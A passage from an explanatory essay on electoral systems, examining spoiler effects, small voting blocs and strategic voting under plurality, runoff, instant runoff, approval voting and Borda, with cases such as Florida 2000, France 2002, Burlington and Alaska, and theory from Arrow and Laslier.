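To estimate the actual share, Herron and Lewis (2006), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, studied nearly 3 million ballot records from ten Florida counties, each showing one anonymous voter's choices in every contest. They used contests other than the presidential race to place voters on a scale from Democratic to Republican, and assumed that Nader's voters would have split between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as other voters at the same point on the scale.

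This gave Gore about 61% of Nader's voters. Two simpler methods, which matched voters by their choices in other contests without using the scale, gave 61% and 57.5%. Nader's voters were much less Democratic than many people assumed. In three statewide contests, 18% of them voted for all three Democrats and 15% for all three Republicans, while 58% of Gore's voters voted for all three Democrats.

The ten counties were relatively Democratic, so Herron and Lewis treat 60% as an upper limit for the whole state. But Gore probably needed much less. By their estimate, Nader's candidacy cost Gore a net 10,911 votes in those ten counties alone. To cancel that out, Nader's roughly 49,000 voters in the rest of Florida would have had to prefer Bush by more than 60 to 40. In exit polls, a third of Nader's supporters said they would have stayed home if he hadn't run. Herron and Lewis doubt this, because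 Nader's voters voted in the other contests at high rates. Even if a third had stayed home, Gore's net loss in the ten counties would still have been over 7,000 votes, far more than Bush's margin.

Nader was almost certainly a spoiler, but only because the election was so close. If 60% of his voters had gone to Gore and 40% to Bush, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush, or 0.3% of the roughly 6 million votes cast in Florida. Bush would still have won if his lead had been half a percentage point.

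Because the margin was 537 votes, many other factors were decisive too. Herron and Lewis estimate that a confusing ballot layout in Palm Beach County reduced Gore's vote relative to Bush's by at least 2,176. They also claim that two minor socialist candidates, Monica Moorehead with 1,804 votes and James Harris with 562, each took enough votes from Gore to change the result. This is possible for Moorehead, since Gore would have needed about 65% of her voters. It is very unlikely for Harris, whose voters would have had to split 550 to 12 in Gore's favour. In the ten counties, only 26% of Harris's voters supported the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and 10% supported the Republican.

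### How often does plurality produce spoilers?

Plurality ballots don't show second choices, so researchers usually estimate how often spoilers occur from elections where voters ranked the candidates. They count only first choices to find the plurality winner, then check whether removing a losing candidate would change the winner.

In Good Good Good's *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, a republished article from December 2025, the mathematicians Ismar Volić, Andy Schultz and David McCune describe an analysis of about 2,000 ranked elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland, and 60 million simulated ones. Plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as instant runoff. The article doesn't give the underlying rates, but it does report that instant runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner less than 1% of the time. If spoilers under instant runoff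 are about that rare, the rate under plurality is at most around 15%.

Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated elections in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* and found that plurality and instant runoff ranked at the bottom on every measure they used. The two groups disagree about instant runoff, but both found that plurality performed badly.

However, a count of first choices on ranked ballots doesn't show what would happen in a plurality election with the same voters. People who can rank candidates can safely put a weak favourite first, but some would abandon that favourite if they had only one vote. Some candidates wouldn't have run under plurality rule. These studies are better evidence of how often votes would split if voters and candidates didn't adapt to the rule.

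### Does adaptation solve the problem?

Defenders of plurality can reply that most potential spoilers never affect the result, because parties hold primaries and make agreements, weak candidates withdraw, and voters move to the front-runners. Some of the earlier studies that Pons and Tricaud review support this view. Several find that the top two candidates generally get a larger share of the vote under plurality than under runoff or proportional rules. Another finds that voters in American primaries waste fewer votes on candidates who are unlikely to win when they have more information.

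The threat of a split vote may also lead candidates to seek broader support. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato, 2024) models an election in which two candidates compete for a divided majority. Under plurality, the stronger of the two needs to unite the majority, so they have a reason to campaign broadly. Under instant runoff, that candidate can appeal to a narrow base and expect second preferences from the other candidate's supporters.

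But adaptation is often incomplete, as the French results and British elections show. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats have regularly split the vote with Labour and the Conservatives in many constituencies since the 1990s.

Adaptation also has drawbacks when it prevents spoilers. *Correcting the Spoiler Effect*, by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform, argues that adaptation discourages candidates with small but legitimate followings from running, entrenches the two main parties and keeps new ideas out of public debate. If so, a low number of spoilers is a poor measure of how well plurality works, because an election with only two candidates can't have a spoiler, even if many voters would have preferred someone who decided not to run.

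I find this reply persuasive, and the voting equilibria suggest a further problem. If the 60 voters in the 40-30-30 contest unite, they defeat C, but whether they elect A or B depends on which one everybody expects to be the front-runner. Polls, endorsements or the last election may determine that expectation. Bouton and Ogden note that in this kind of model, an option can be a serious contender even if every voter ranks it below another option. For example, all 60 voters could prefer A to B but still elect B because they expected the contest to be between B and C.

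Small blocs also keep some of their power after the majority has united. Suppose B's 30 supporters agree to vote for A, who then leads C by 60 to 40. If 21 of them go back to B, C wins again, so A has a reason to make concessions to them. If the concessions keep them voting for A, B's supporters have influenced policy without spoiling the election.

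## What happens to small blocs when there is a runoff?

A runoff gives a divided majority a second chance to unite. In the 40-30-30 contest, C leads the first round but would lose the second by 60 to 40 to either A or B, so C's supporters lose the advantage they had under plurality. But A and B are tied in the first round, so one extra vote for either decides which of them faces C and wins.

A bloc can decide a runoff by affecting which options survive the count or by choosing between the last two. The hiring committee's group of 3 scored one half because it chose between the larger groups' favourites in the final round. In elections with thousands of voters, influence over which options reach that round can matter just as much.

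### Surviving and winning

Suppose 100 people choose among a left-wing option L, a moderate option M and a right-wing option R.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 36 | L M R |
| 18 | M R L |
| 12 | M L R |
| 34 | R M L |

Nobody ranks M last, and M would beat L by 64 to 36 and R by 66 to 34. But M has only 30 first places, so M drops out and R beats L by 52 to 48. If everyone votes sincerely, R wins under both kinds of runoff. Theorists call this a centre squeeze, because the options on either side leave the middle one with too few first places. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) identifies a real case in the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia.

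M's supporters decide the final. If three of the 18 who prefer R to L preferred L instead, L would win 51 to 49.

L's supporters can decide who reaches the final. If five of them vote for M, M has 35 votes, R has 34 and L has 31. L then drops out and M beats R easily, so the five voters get their second choice instead of their last. This is compromise voting, the same tactic that B's supporters could use under plurality.

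With more than three options, a small bloc's first-choice votes for a minor option can help a similar option reach the final of an instant runoff, because they can transfer to it when the minor option is eliminated. They can't do this in a two-round runoff, where first-round votes don't transfer. *Stable Voting* (2021) gives an example from a 2007 council election in Govan, Glasgow, with the ballots recounted as if there were only one seat. Allison Hunter and John Flanagan had the most first choices, and Flanagan would have won a two-round runoff by 86 votes. Hunter wins under instant runoff, so transferred ballots must have carried another candidate past Flanagan before the final.

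### France in 2002

Sixteen candidates ran in the 2002 French presidential election. Most people expected the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, to face the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, in the second round, but Jospin came third, behind Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front. The official results in the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Scrutin des 5 et 19 décembre 1965*, a page that covers presidential elections up to 2012, give Chirac 5,665,855 votes, Le Pen 4,804,713 and Jospin 4,610,113. Jospin missed the second round by 194,600 votes, or 0.7% of valid votes.

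Seven smaller left-wing candidates received 7.6 million votes between them, far more than Jospin. The last column shows what share of each candidate's voters would have had to switch to Jospin to put him ahead of Le Pen.

| Candidate | Position | Votes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arlette Laguiller | Trotskyist | 1,630,045 | 12% |
| Jean-Pierre Chevènement | Left-wing nationalist | 1,518,528 | 13% |
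| Noël Mamère | Green | 1,495,724 | 13% |
| Olivier Besancenot | Trotskyist | 1,210,562 | 16% |
| Robert Hue | Communist | 960,480 | 20% |
| Christiane Taubira | Centre-left | 660,447 | 29% |
| Daniel Gluckstein | Trotskyist | 132,686 | Too few votes |

Six of the seven blocs could therefore each have put Jospin in the second round alone. None of them could have changed the result of that round, since Chirac beat Le Pen by 82.2% to 17.8%.

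But not all of these voters were natural Jospin supporters. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, observed that people generally saw Laguiller as further from Jospin than Jospin was from Chirac. The far right was also divided between Le Pen and Bruno Mégret, who received 667,026 votes. Le Pen's lead over Jospin would probably have been larger without Mégret.

It is also unclear whether the smaller candidates changed who became president. Chirac had beaten Jospin by 52.6% to 47.4% in 1995, and might have beaten him again. The ballots show only that small blocs could have changed Chirac's runoff opponent.

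The left had last missed the second round in 1969, according to Le Monde's *L'extrême droite approche 20 % des suffrages*. Official figures show that the Communist Jacques Duclos missed the runoff by 460,328 votes that year, while three other left-wing candidates received 2.2 million votes between them.

An instant runoff would have let supporters of the smaller candidates rank Jospin next. Even if every Mégret ballot had moved to Le Pen, Jospin would have overtaken Le Pen with a net gain of about 11% of the 7.6 million ballots cast for the other left-wing candidates, leaving aside transfers from the remaining candidates. Similar options can't split the vote under instant runoff if every voter ranks them next to each other.

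### Burlington and Alaska

Ranked ballots record second choices, which French ballots don't, so researchers can use them to check who would have won other pairings. Two American elections are well known because the instant-runoff winner would have lost head-to-head to a candidate who was eliminated earlier.

The first is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The second is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, the state's first use of ranked ballots. The Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. The Burlington figures below come from the ballot table in Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, after two weaker candidates had dropped out. The Alaska figures come from Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special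 Election for US House*.

| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First places | Wright 3,297, Kiss 2,982, Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799, Palin 58,973, Begich 53,810 |
| Final | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Third-placed candidate against the winner | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Third-placed candidate against the other finalist | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |

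Montroll and Begich were the Condorcet winners, but each was eliminated after coming third in first-choice votes. Wright and Palin were spoilers, because Montroll would have beaten Kiss in Burlington if Wright hadn't run, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in Alaska if Palin hadn't run.

FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect* calls the claim about Wright misleading. He was a different kind of spoiler from Nader, since he had the most first-choice votes. In an instant runoff with three options, only a finalist can be a spoiler. An option like Nader can't be one, because the option with the fewest first-choice votes drops out before the final, which is the same whether or not that option runs.

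A small bloc could still have changed either result. In Burlington, 1,513 voters ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third. If 429 of them, just under 5% of all voters, had put Montroll first, Wright would have dropped out and Montroll would have won. In Alaska, 34,049 voters ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third. If 2,582 of them, or 1.4% of all voters, had put Begich first, he would have won.

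Other voters ranked neither finalist, so their ballots didn't count in the final round. Election officials call a ballot with no remaining choices exhausted. In Alaska, 11,290 people voted only for Begich, more than twice Peltola's final lead of 5,240. In Burlington, 455 people voted only for Montroll, and Kiss won by 250. Each bloc was large enough to decide the winner if it strongly favored one finalist, though some of these voters may have had no preference. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) found that exhausted ballots could have changed the winner in only 3 of 110 ranked elections.

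### When more votes make an option lose

In a runoff, unlike in most elections, extra votes can make a winning candidate lose, because they can change which opponent the candidate faces. Theorists call a rule non-monotonic if moving the winner up some voters' rankings can make that candidate lose.

R won the contest among L, M and R. Suppose seven of L's supporters now put R first. R then has 41 first places, M has 30 and L has 29. L drops out instead of M, and L's remaining ballots go to M, who beats R by 59 to 41. The seven extra votes make R lose because R now faces M in the runoff instead of L, and R can beat L but not M.

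The same could have happened in Alaska. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. In Burlington, Kiss would have lost to Montroll if 750 of Wright's voters had ranked Kiss first.

Some Alaskans helped to elect their last choice by voting. If 6,000 of those who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. Theorists call this a no-show paradox.

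Voters can also exploit the order of elimination by helping a weak opponent survive, a tactic called pushover. In the last version of the example, R has 41 first places and loses to M. If two of R's supporters vote for L in the first round, L has 31 votes and M has 30, so M drops out and R wins the final. The tactic is easier in a two-round runoff because the two voters can return to R in the second round, whereas in an instant runoff their ballots stay with L.

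A small bloc could have changed the winner of a 2021 Minneapolis council race. Cam Gordon was eliminated 79 votes behind Robin Wonsley Worlobah, who then narrowly beat Yusra Arab. Graham-Squire and McCune found that Arab would have won if 80 of the voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had ranked Gordon first and Arab second. Worlobah would then have been eliminated, and Arab would have beaten Gordon. Those 80 voters cast less than 1% of the ballots that ranked any of the three candidates.

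But on the same ballots, the tactic would have worked only with 80 to 112 voters, while 113 would have elected Gordon. Compromise voting can also fail when too many voters do it. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, 27,661 voters ranked Shawn Bunney first and Calvin Goings second, and Pat McCarthy won. If 15,000 of them had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated and Goings would have won. If all 27,661 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won. A small bloc could therefore achieve what a larger bloc with the same preferences couldn't.

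### Strategic voting in runoffs

Duverger expected voters to abandon weak candidates less often under a runoff than under plurality, because they can vote for their favourite first and choose between the finalists later. *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (Bouton, 2013) modelled runoffs with three candidates and strategic voters, and found that runoffs also have equilibria in which only two candidates get votes.

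The 40-30-30 contest shows why. Suppose B's supporters all vote for A because they expect A and C to be the front-runners. A then wins outright with 60 votes. One voter who goes back to B can't get B into a second round, and in a closer contest might stop A from winning outright and give C another chance. So B's supporters stay with A, and the election never tests how much support B has.

Bouton also found that sincere voting isn't always an equilibrium. His third result is that in countries where a candidate can win in the first round with less than half the vote, a candidate who would lose to either rival head-to-head can win systematically. He calls this the Ortega effect. If the threshold were 40%, C could win the 40-30-30 contest in the first round, just as under plurality.

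*Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) extended the analysis to all possible preferences among three candidates, with a threshold of half the vote. Equilibria with only two serious candidates always exist. There may also be one in which all three get votes, but not everyone votes sincerely in it and nobody uses pushover. Two studies by Blais that the paper cites, based on surveys of the 2002 French election, likewise found no sign of pushover, though they did find strategic voting.

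Laboratory evidence also suggests that runoffs leave voters with a reason to coordinate. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues gave subjects the preferences of a divided majority and found that they coordinated about as much under runoff as under plurality. Real voters can be much less coordinated. In France in 2002, 47% voted for one of the thirteen candidates outside the top three. The model is better at explaining why voters may still desert small candidates when there is a runoff than at predicting how many votes those candidates will get.

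### How often do these problems occur?

Graham-Squire and McCune's 2023 study covers 182 American instant-runoff elections from 2004 to 2022 in which no candidate had a first-round majority. Three had a spoiler: Burlington, Alaska and the 2021 Minneapolis race. The Condorcet winner lost in two elections. Four had some form of non-monotonicity, and one, Alaska, had a no-show paradox. Compromise voting could have changed the winner in 3.8%. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 other ranked elections had a first-round majority, which rules out all of these problems, so the overall rates are lower. However, their computer search can miss non-monotonic results, especially with many candidates.

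Scottish council elections use a related system, the single transferable vote, to fill several seats at once. An earlier search by the same two researchers found 21 cases among 1,079 elections in which extra support could have cost a winner a seat. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, McCune and Wilson, 2024) examined 999 of these elections and found spoilers in 49. Under Meek, a different method of transferring votes, the number fell to 24. These rates aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because a spoiler in a council election only has to change one of several winners.

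In the study by Volić, Schultz and McCune, plurality produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as instant runoff. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* summarises the full dataset of about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods were the least prone to spoilers.

With three options, instant runoff has a spoiler only when plurality also has one on the same ballots. If instant runoff has a spoiler, it is the losing finalist, without whom the eliminated option would have beaten the winner. When the instant-runoff winner also has the most first places, as Peltola did, plurality elects the same option and has the same spoiler. When the losing finalist has the most, as Wright did, plurality elects that finalist, and the eliminated option is a spoiler because the instant-runoff winner would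 have won without it.

Critics of instant runoff put more weight on the exceptions. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) treat Alaska's first ranked election as a warning that the system may fail to elect the candidate voters most prefer, and they dispute that it will reduce polarisation. Graham-Squire and McCune instead attribute Alaska's result to a close contest and unusual candidates. They think it is reasonable to keep using instant runoff, but accept that one failure in an important election could matter more than a low average failure rate.

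Both readings fit the data. In all three American elections with spoilers, the last two candidates competing for a place in the final were close, separated by 0.9% of the ballots in Minneapolis, 2.7% in Alaska and 4.8% in Burlington. Small blocs have the most power in close three-way contests, but most elections aren't like that, which keeps the overall rate of spoilers low. The low rate is therefore good evidence that runoffs usually work well, but much weaker evidence about what happens when three options have similar support.

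Voters who have that power may not use it. Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska was the only election in their data where voters could have worked out that they should compromise, since Palin was polarising and likely to lose to Peltola. Three months later, Alaskans voted on the same three candidates again, plus a fourth who got less than 2%. Palin's supporters now knew how the first election had turned out, but she still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and she beat Palin by a wider margin.

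## Does approval voting weaken or strengthen small blocs?

Under approval voting, a voter can support a second option without taking a vote away from the first. In the 40-30-30 contest, the 60 voters who rank C last can all approve both A and B, which gives A and B 60 approvals each and leaves C with 40. Under plurality, they would have to agree in advance on which of the two to back in order to beat C. Miller points out that this is why running two similar candidates doesn't hurt a party under approval voting.

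But A and B are now tied, and any one of the 60 can break the tie by approving only one of them. A small bloc therefore gets its leverage from choosing how many options to approve.

C can still win if enough of the 60 approve only their favourite. Each A supporter who does this deprives B of an approval, and vice versa. Both totals have to fall below 40, so C needs at least 21 single-approval voters in each camp, or 42 of the 60. If C instead had 48 supporters and A and B had 26 each, five in each camp would be enough, or ten of the 100 voters. In general, the number in each camp must exceed the majority's lead over C, so approval voting protects a large majority better than a narrow one.

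### The same rankings with different winners

*The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1988) gives an example with 15 voters. Six rank the options A C B, five B C A and four C B A. The table starts with everyone approving only their favourite.

| Second choices approved | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
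| Two of the group of 4 add B | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Three of the group of 5 add C | 6 | 5 | 7 | C |

No voter's ranking changes, and in both cases the voters who add a second choice get a winner they prefer to A. Two voters are enough to elect B. They could also have elected B under plurality by switching their votes from C, but approval voting lets them do it while still supporting C.

Saari and Van Newenhizen proved that with three or more options, there are profiles of voter rankings for which approval voting can produce every possible ordering of the options, even when every voter is sincere. For example, if equal numbers of voters hold each possible ranking and everyone approves the same number of options, all the options tie. Small changes in how many options some voters approve can then put the totals in any order. The same thing can happen when there is a Condorcet winner, and even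 when the plurality count agrees with every head-to-head vote. These examples survive small changes in the electorate, so they aren't isolated cases, but that doesn't establish how common they are.

Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, worked out which options can win with sincere ballots. An option does best when everyone who ranks it last approves only their favourite, and everyone else approves it along with everything they like more. So an option X cannot win if, for some rival Y, the voters who rank Y first and X last outnumber those who prefer X to Y. In the 40-30-30 contest, C can win because only 30 voters put A first and C last, while 40 prefer C to A. If the other 60 voters all put A first and C last, C could not win with sincere ballots.

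### Responsiveness or indeterminacy?

Saari and Van Newenhizen thought this flexibility disqualified approval voting as a reform. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, the rule's best-known advocates, disagreed. In *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988), they and Merrill accepted that one profile can have several outcomes but called this a virtue. The number of options a voter approves can show whether they like their second choice almost as much as their first or barely tolerate it, which a ranking doesn't show. They also argued that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters.

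In their response, Saari and Van Newenhizen complained that this defence included no comparison of the rule's drawbacks and benefits. They claimed that most profiles are indeterminate, and that "small, maverick groups could determine the AV outcome".

In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari compared rules by counting the profiles in which a small group could reverse the order of two options to its advantage by changing its ballots. He treated every division of the electorate among the possible rankings as equally likely. With three options, the Borda count gave small groups the fewest opportunities, while plurality and approval voting both did poorly. But he expected Borda to do badly against large, well-organised groups, and he showed that the right assumptions about the electorate can make any rule that scores options by their rank look best. His count also treats a sincere voter's decision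 to approve one more option as manipulation if it changes the result, whereas Brams and Fishburn would call it responsiveness.

Brams and Sanver later defended approval voting by arguing that voters' judgements about which options are acceptable should take precedence over electing a Condorcet or Borda winner. This is persuasive if each voter has a fixed standard of acceptability, because two electorates with the same rankings may then find different options acceptable. It is much less persuasive if voters change their standards in response to polls, because a new poll could then change the winner without anyone changing their opinion of the options.

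In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn proved that if every voter divides the options into two classes and is indifferent within each, approval voting ensures the choice of a Condorcet winner. No other single-ballot system without rankings does so. Saari and Van Newenhizen called the two-class assumption controversial, and it removes the difficult choice of whether to approve a second option that the voter likes less than the first.

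### The Burr dilemma

In the 1800 American presidential election, each elector cast two equal votes. *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting* (Nagel, 2006) describes this system as a variant of approval voting. Thomas Jefferson's party wanted him as president and Aaron Burr as vice-president, but its electors all voted for both. Jefferson and Burr tied with 73 votes each, ahead of John Adams with 65, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson. One elector could have prevented the tie by withholding a vote from Burr. Adams's party had taken this precaution, and his running mate finished one vote behind him.

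Nagel attributes the tie more to a conflict built into approval voting, which he calls the Burr dilemma, than to miscalculation. Two candidates who appeal to the same voters need each other's supporters, but each also wants to finish ahead of the other. The 40-30-30 contest shows how this works if each camp acts together.

| | B's supporters approve both | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
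| **A's supporters approve both** | A and B tie with 60 | B wins with 60 |
| **A's supporters approve only A** | A wins with 60 | C wins with 40 |

Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Each camp does best if it holds out and the other gives way, but if both hold out, both get the result they like least. In each of the two equilibria, one camp shares its approvals and the other refuses to. Nagel argues that the advantage goes to whichever candidate leads at the start, or to the less cooperative one if they are level.

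A few voters can decide which of the majority's two candidates wins by approving only their favorite, but the other camp can do the same. If three of B's supporters approve only B and everyone else in the majority approves both, B wins 60 to 57. If five of A's supporters then approve only A, A leads 57 to 55. Once 21 voters in each camp approve only their favorite, A and B each fall to 39 approvals and C wins. Small groups can therefore choose between allies at little risk when the majority is large, but they may elect the opponent when the majority is narrow.

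Smith and Smith, who campaign for range voting, in which voters score each option, accept that the dilemma is real. But they note that Jefferson and Burr both beat their opponents in 1800, so retaliation didn't cause the other side to win. They identify only one election where it plausibly did, Portugal's 1986 presidential election. They also name three elections in which they think strategic voting would have caused similar trouble under instant runoff, though they admit that these are too few cases to show which problem is more common.

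*One Person Many Votes* (2008) is more favourable to approval voting. It models a divided majority and finds that approval voting, unlike plurality and runoffs, has a single equilibrium, in which the majority elects the candidate it would prefer if fully informed. The dilemma is weaker when voters decide for themselves. If many of A's and B's supporters approve only their favourite, C becomes the main threat, which gives each of them a reason to approve both. Nagel's worry applies more to party leaders who can direct their supporters and would rather risk losing to C than give way.

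### Laslier's leader rule

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, showed that a voter's best ballot can depend only on their preferences and on which two options are likely to get the most and second-most approvals. The voter should approve every option they prefer to the expected leader and none they like less. They should approve the leader only if they prefer it to the expected runner-up. Laslier named this the "Leader Rule" in the published version of the paper (2009).

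The reasoning depends on which ties are most likely. Laslier assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so the totals are slightly uncertain. As the electorate grows, ties for first place become very rare, but some become much rarer than others. If a trailing option ties for first, it is far more likely to tie with the leader than with anyone else, so the voter approves it if they prefer it to the leader. The leader's most likely tie is with the runner-up, so the voter approves the leader if they prefer it to the runner-up. The resulting ballot is always sincere, meaning the voter never approves one option while leaving out another they like more.

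We can apply the rule to the earlier centre squeeze, in which a runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner, M. The rankings were L M R for 36 voters, M R L for 18, M L R for 12 and R M L for 34.

| Expected leader and runner-up | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then L | 48 | 66 | 52 |
| L, then R | 48 | 64 | 52 |
| M, then L | 36 | 64 | 34 |

M wins in every row, but only the last forecast is correct, so the last row is the equilibrium. Every voter approves exactly one of the leader and the runner-up, which turns the election into a head-to-head vote between M and L. Fifteen of the voters who approve M would have to switch to L to change the winner, whereas three voters were enough in the runoff.

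Laslier proved that the winner of any equilibrium without ties is a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest challenger, there is exactly one such equilibrium. The theorem requires a large electorate, strict preferences and a shared, accurate forecast of the top two. Without a Condorcet winner, there is no stable forecast unless some options tie. In the earlier three-way cycle, for example, if everybody expects A to finish first and C second, two thirds of voters approve C and only a third approve A. Any announced winner loses to an option that more than half the voters prefer to it, so a bloc that can influence the forecast may influence the result.

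The theorem also deals with voters acting individually, so it leaves out some of the power of organised blocs. Suppose that in the 40-30-30 contest 21 of C's supporters prefer A to B and the other 19 prefer B to A. A is then the Condorcet winner. If voters expect A to lead B, then under the leader rule A's and B's supporters approve only their favourites, while C's supporters also approve their second choice. A gets 51 approvals, B 49 and C 40. But if 22 of C's supporters withdraw their second approvals, 12 from A and 10 from B, C wins with 40 against 39 for each of the others. None of the 22 could achieve this alone, so the example doesn't contradict Laslier's result.

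A would be much safer if B's supporters also approved A, raising A's total to 81. Brams and Sanver proved that sincere ballots can always elect a Condorcet winner while leaving no group able to get a result it prefers by changing its votes. But here that depends on B's supporters approving A, the option most likely to beat B, which they would not do if they followed the leader rule.

### Approval voting in practice

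Researchers have tested approval voting alongside French presidential elections since 2002. In that year's experiment, voters approved just over three of the sixteen candidates on average. The estimated approval scores were 36.7% for Jacques Chirac, 32.9% for Lionel Jospin and 25.1% for Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had narrowly beaten Jospin to the second round in the real election. In a study during the 2012 election, approval and score voting helped candidates with broad appeal and hurt polarising ones. The experimental ballots didn't count towards the official results, though, so voters and campaigns had little reason to act strategically.

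Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018 and first used it in 2020 to fill two seats on its city commission. Voters approved an average of 2.3 candidates, only slightly more than the two they could have voted for under plurality voting. The state legislature banned approval voting in 2025.

St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in 2020 for nonpartisan primaries, from which the top two candidates advance to a second election. Before the vote, Nagel warned in Penn Today's *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections* that if everybody approved only one candidate, the system would collapse into conventional voting. In the 2021 mayoral primary, 57% of voters approved Tishaura Jones, 46% Cara Spencer, 39% Lewis Reed and 14% Andrew Jones. That is 1.56 approvals per ballot, so at least 44% of voters must have approved only one candidate. Some may have found only one acceptable,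 and others may have wanted to avoid helping their favourite's rivals, but the totals don't show how many had each reason.

Merrill and Nagel (1987) found in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules* that combining approval ballots with several rounds can encourage insincere voting. For example, a voter who is confident that their favourite will advance may also approve a weak opponent for the favourite to face in the next round. Ordinary runoffs allow the same tactic, known as pushover. Missouri banned ranked-choice voting by constitutional amendment in 2024, but the amendment exempted St. Louis's approval voting system, and the city used it again in its 2025 mayoral primary.

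## Can a voting rule stop similar options from splitting or multiplying support?

Under plurality, runoffs and approval voting, a losing option can change which other option wins. The American economist Kenneth Arrow studied a condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, that would prevent this. It requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two. Plurality violates it in the 40-30-30 contest, where C finishes ahead of A. If B's 30 supporters move B from first place to last, A overtakes C by 60 to 40, although no voter has changed how they rank A and C relative to each other.

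### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1950 that no acceptable rule for ranking three or more options satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. If a rule meets this condition, produces a group ranking from every possible set of voters' rankings, and puts one option above another whenever every voter does, then one voter must be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

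The proof uses coalitions that get their way whenever their members agree, whatever everyone else wants. The whole electorate is one. Suppose we divide any such coalition into two parts and the voters have these rankings.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the coalition | A B C |
| Second part of the coalition | B C A |
| Everyone else | C A B |

The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group must rank B above C. If the group also ranks B above A, the second part gets its way alone, because all other voters prefer A to B. If it doesn't, A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first part gets its way alone, because all other voters prefer C to A. Independence means that the successful part would win the same disagreement however anyone ranked the third option, and a slightly longer argument extends its power to every other pair. So a smaller coalition also gets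 its way whenever its members agree, and repeated division eventually leaves a single voter with that power.

These rankings produce Condorcet's cycle again. Head-to-head majority votes treat each pair of options separately, but in a cycle they don't produce an overall ranking. A rule that breaks the cycle without a dictator has to let other options affect how it ranks each pair.

### Clones can hurt or help

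In *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*, Tideman (1987) proposed a weaker condition that covers only similar options. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to one another, though voters may disagree about their order. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether a given non-clone wins. So if a clone won before the removal, one of the remaining clones must win afterwards.

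Plurality fails because clones split their side's votes, as A and B do in the 40-30-30 contest.

The Borda count has the opposite problem, because adding a similar option can multiply support instead of splitting it. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. If B2 is added and everyone ranks it directly behind B, then B beats A by 140 points to 120.

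| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A B B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B B2 A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins 140 to 120, although 60 voters still prefer A. B's supporters rank B2 between B and A, so each of their ballots now gives B two more points than A, while each ballot from A's supporters still gives A only one more point than B.

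A small group that can nominate duplicates can therefore gain power without gaining voters. Suppose each side nominates several versions of its option, and all voters rank the versions of each option in the same order. The winning side is then the one with the larger number of voters multiplied by versions. Ten voters with ten versions of B can beat 90 voters with one version of A, because 10 × 10 is more than 90 × 1. The 90 could regain the lead by nominating a second version of A, but the ten could take it back by nominating nine more versions of B.

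The tactic depends on opponents ranking the duplicates below the original. In the example with 100 voters, if 21 of A's supporters rank B2 above B, B falls to 119 points and A wins with 120. If voters on both sides split evenly over whether to rank B or B2 higher, each gets 90 points and A wins by 30. The most useful duplicate is therefore slightly worse than the original, so that no voter prefers it.

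Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, also fails. In a three-way cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each option has one victory. Adding a clone directly behind A gives A and C a second victory each, and B drops out of the tie.

### Three rules that pass

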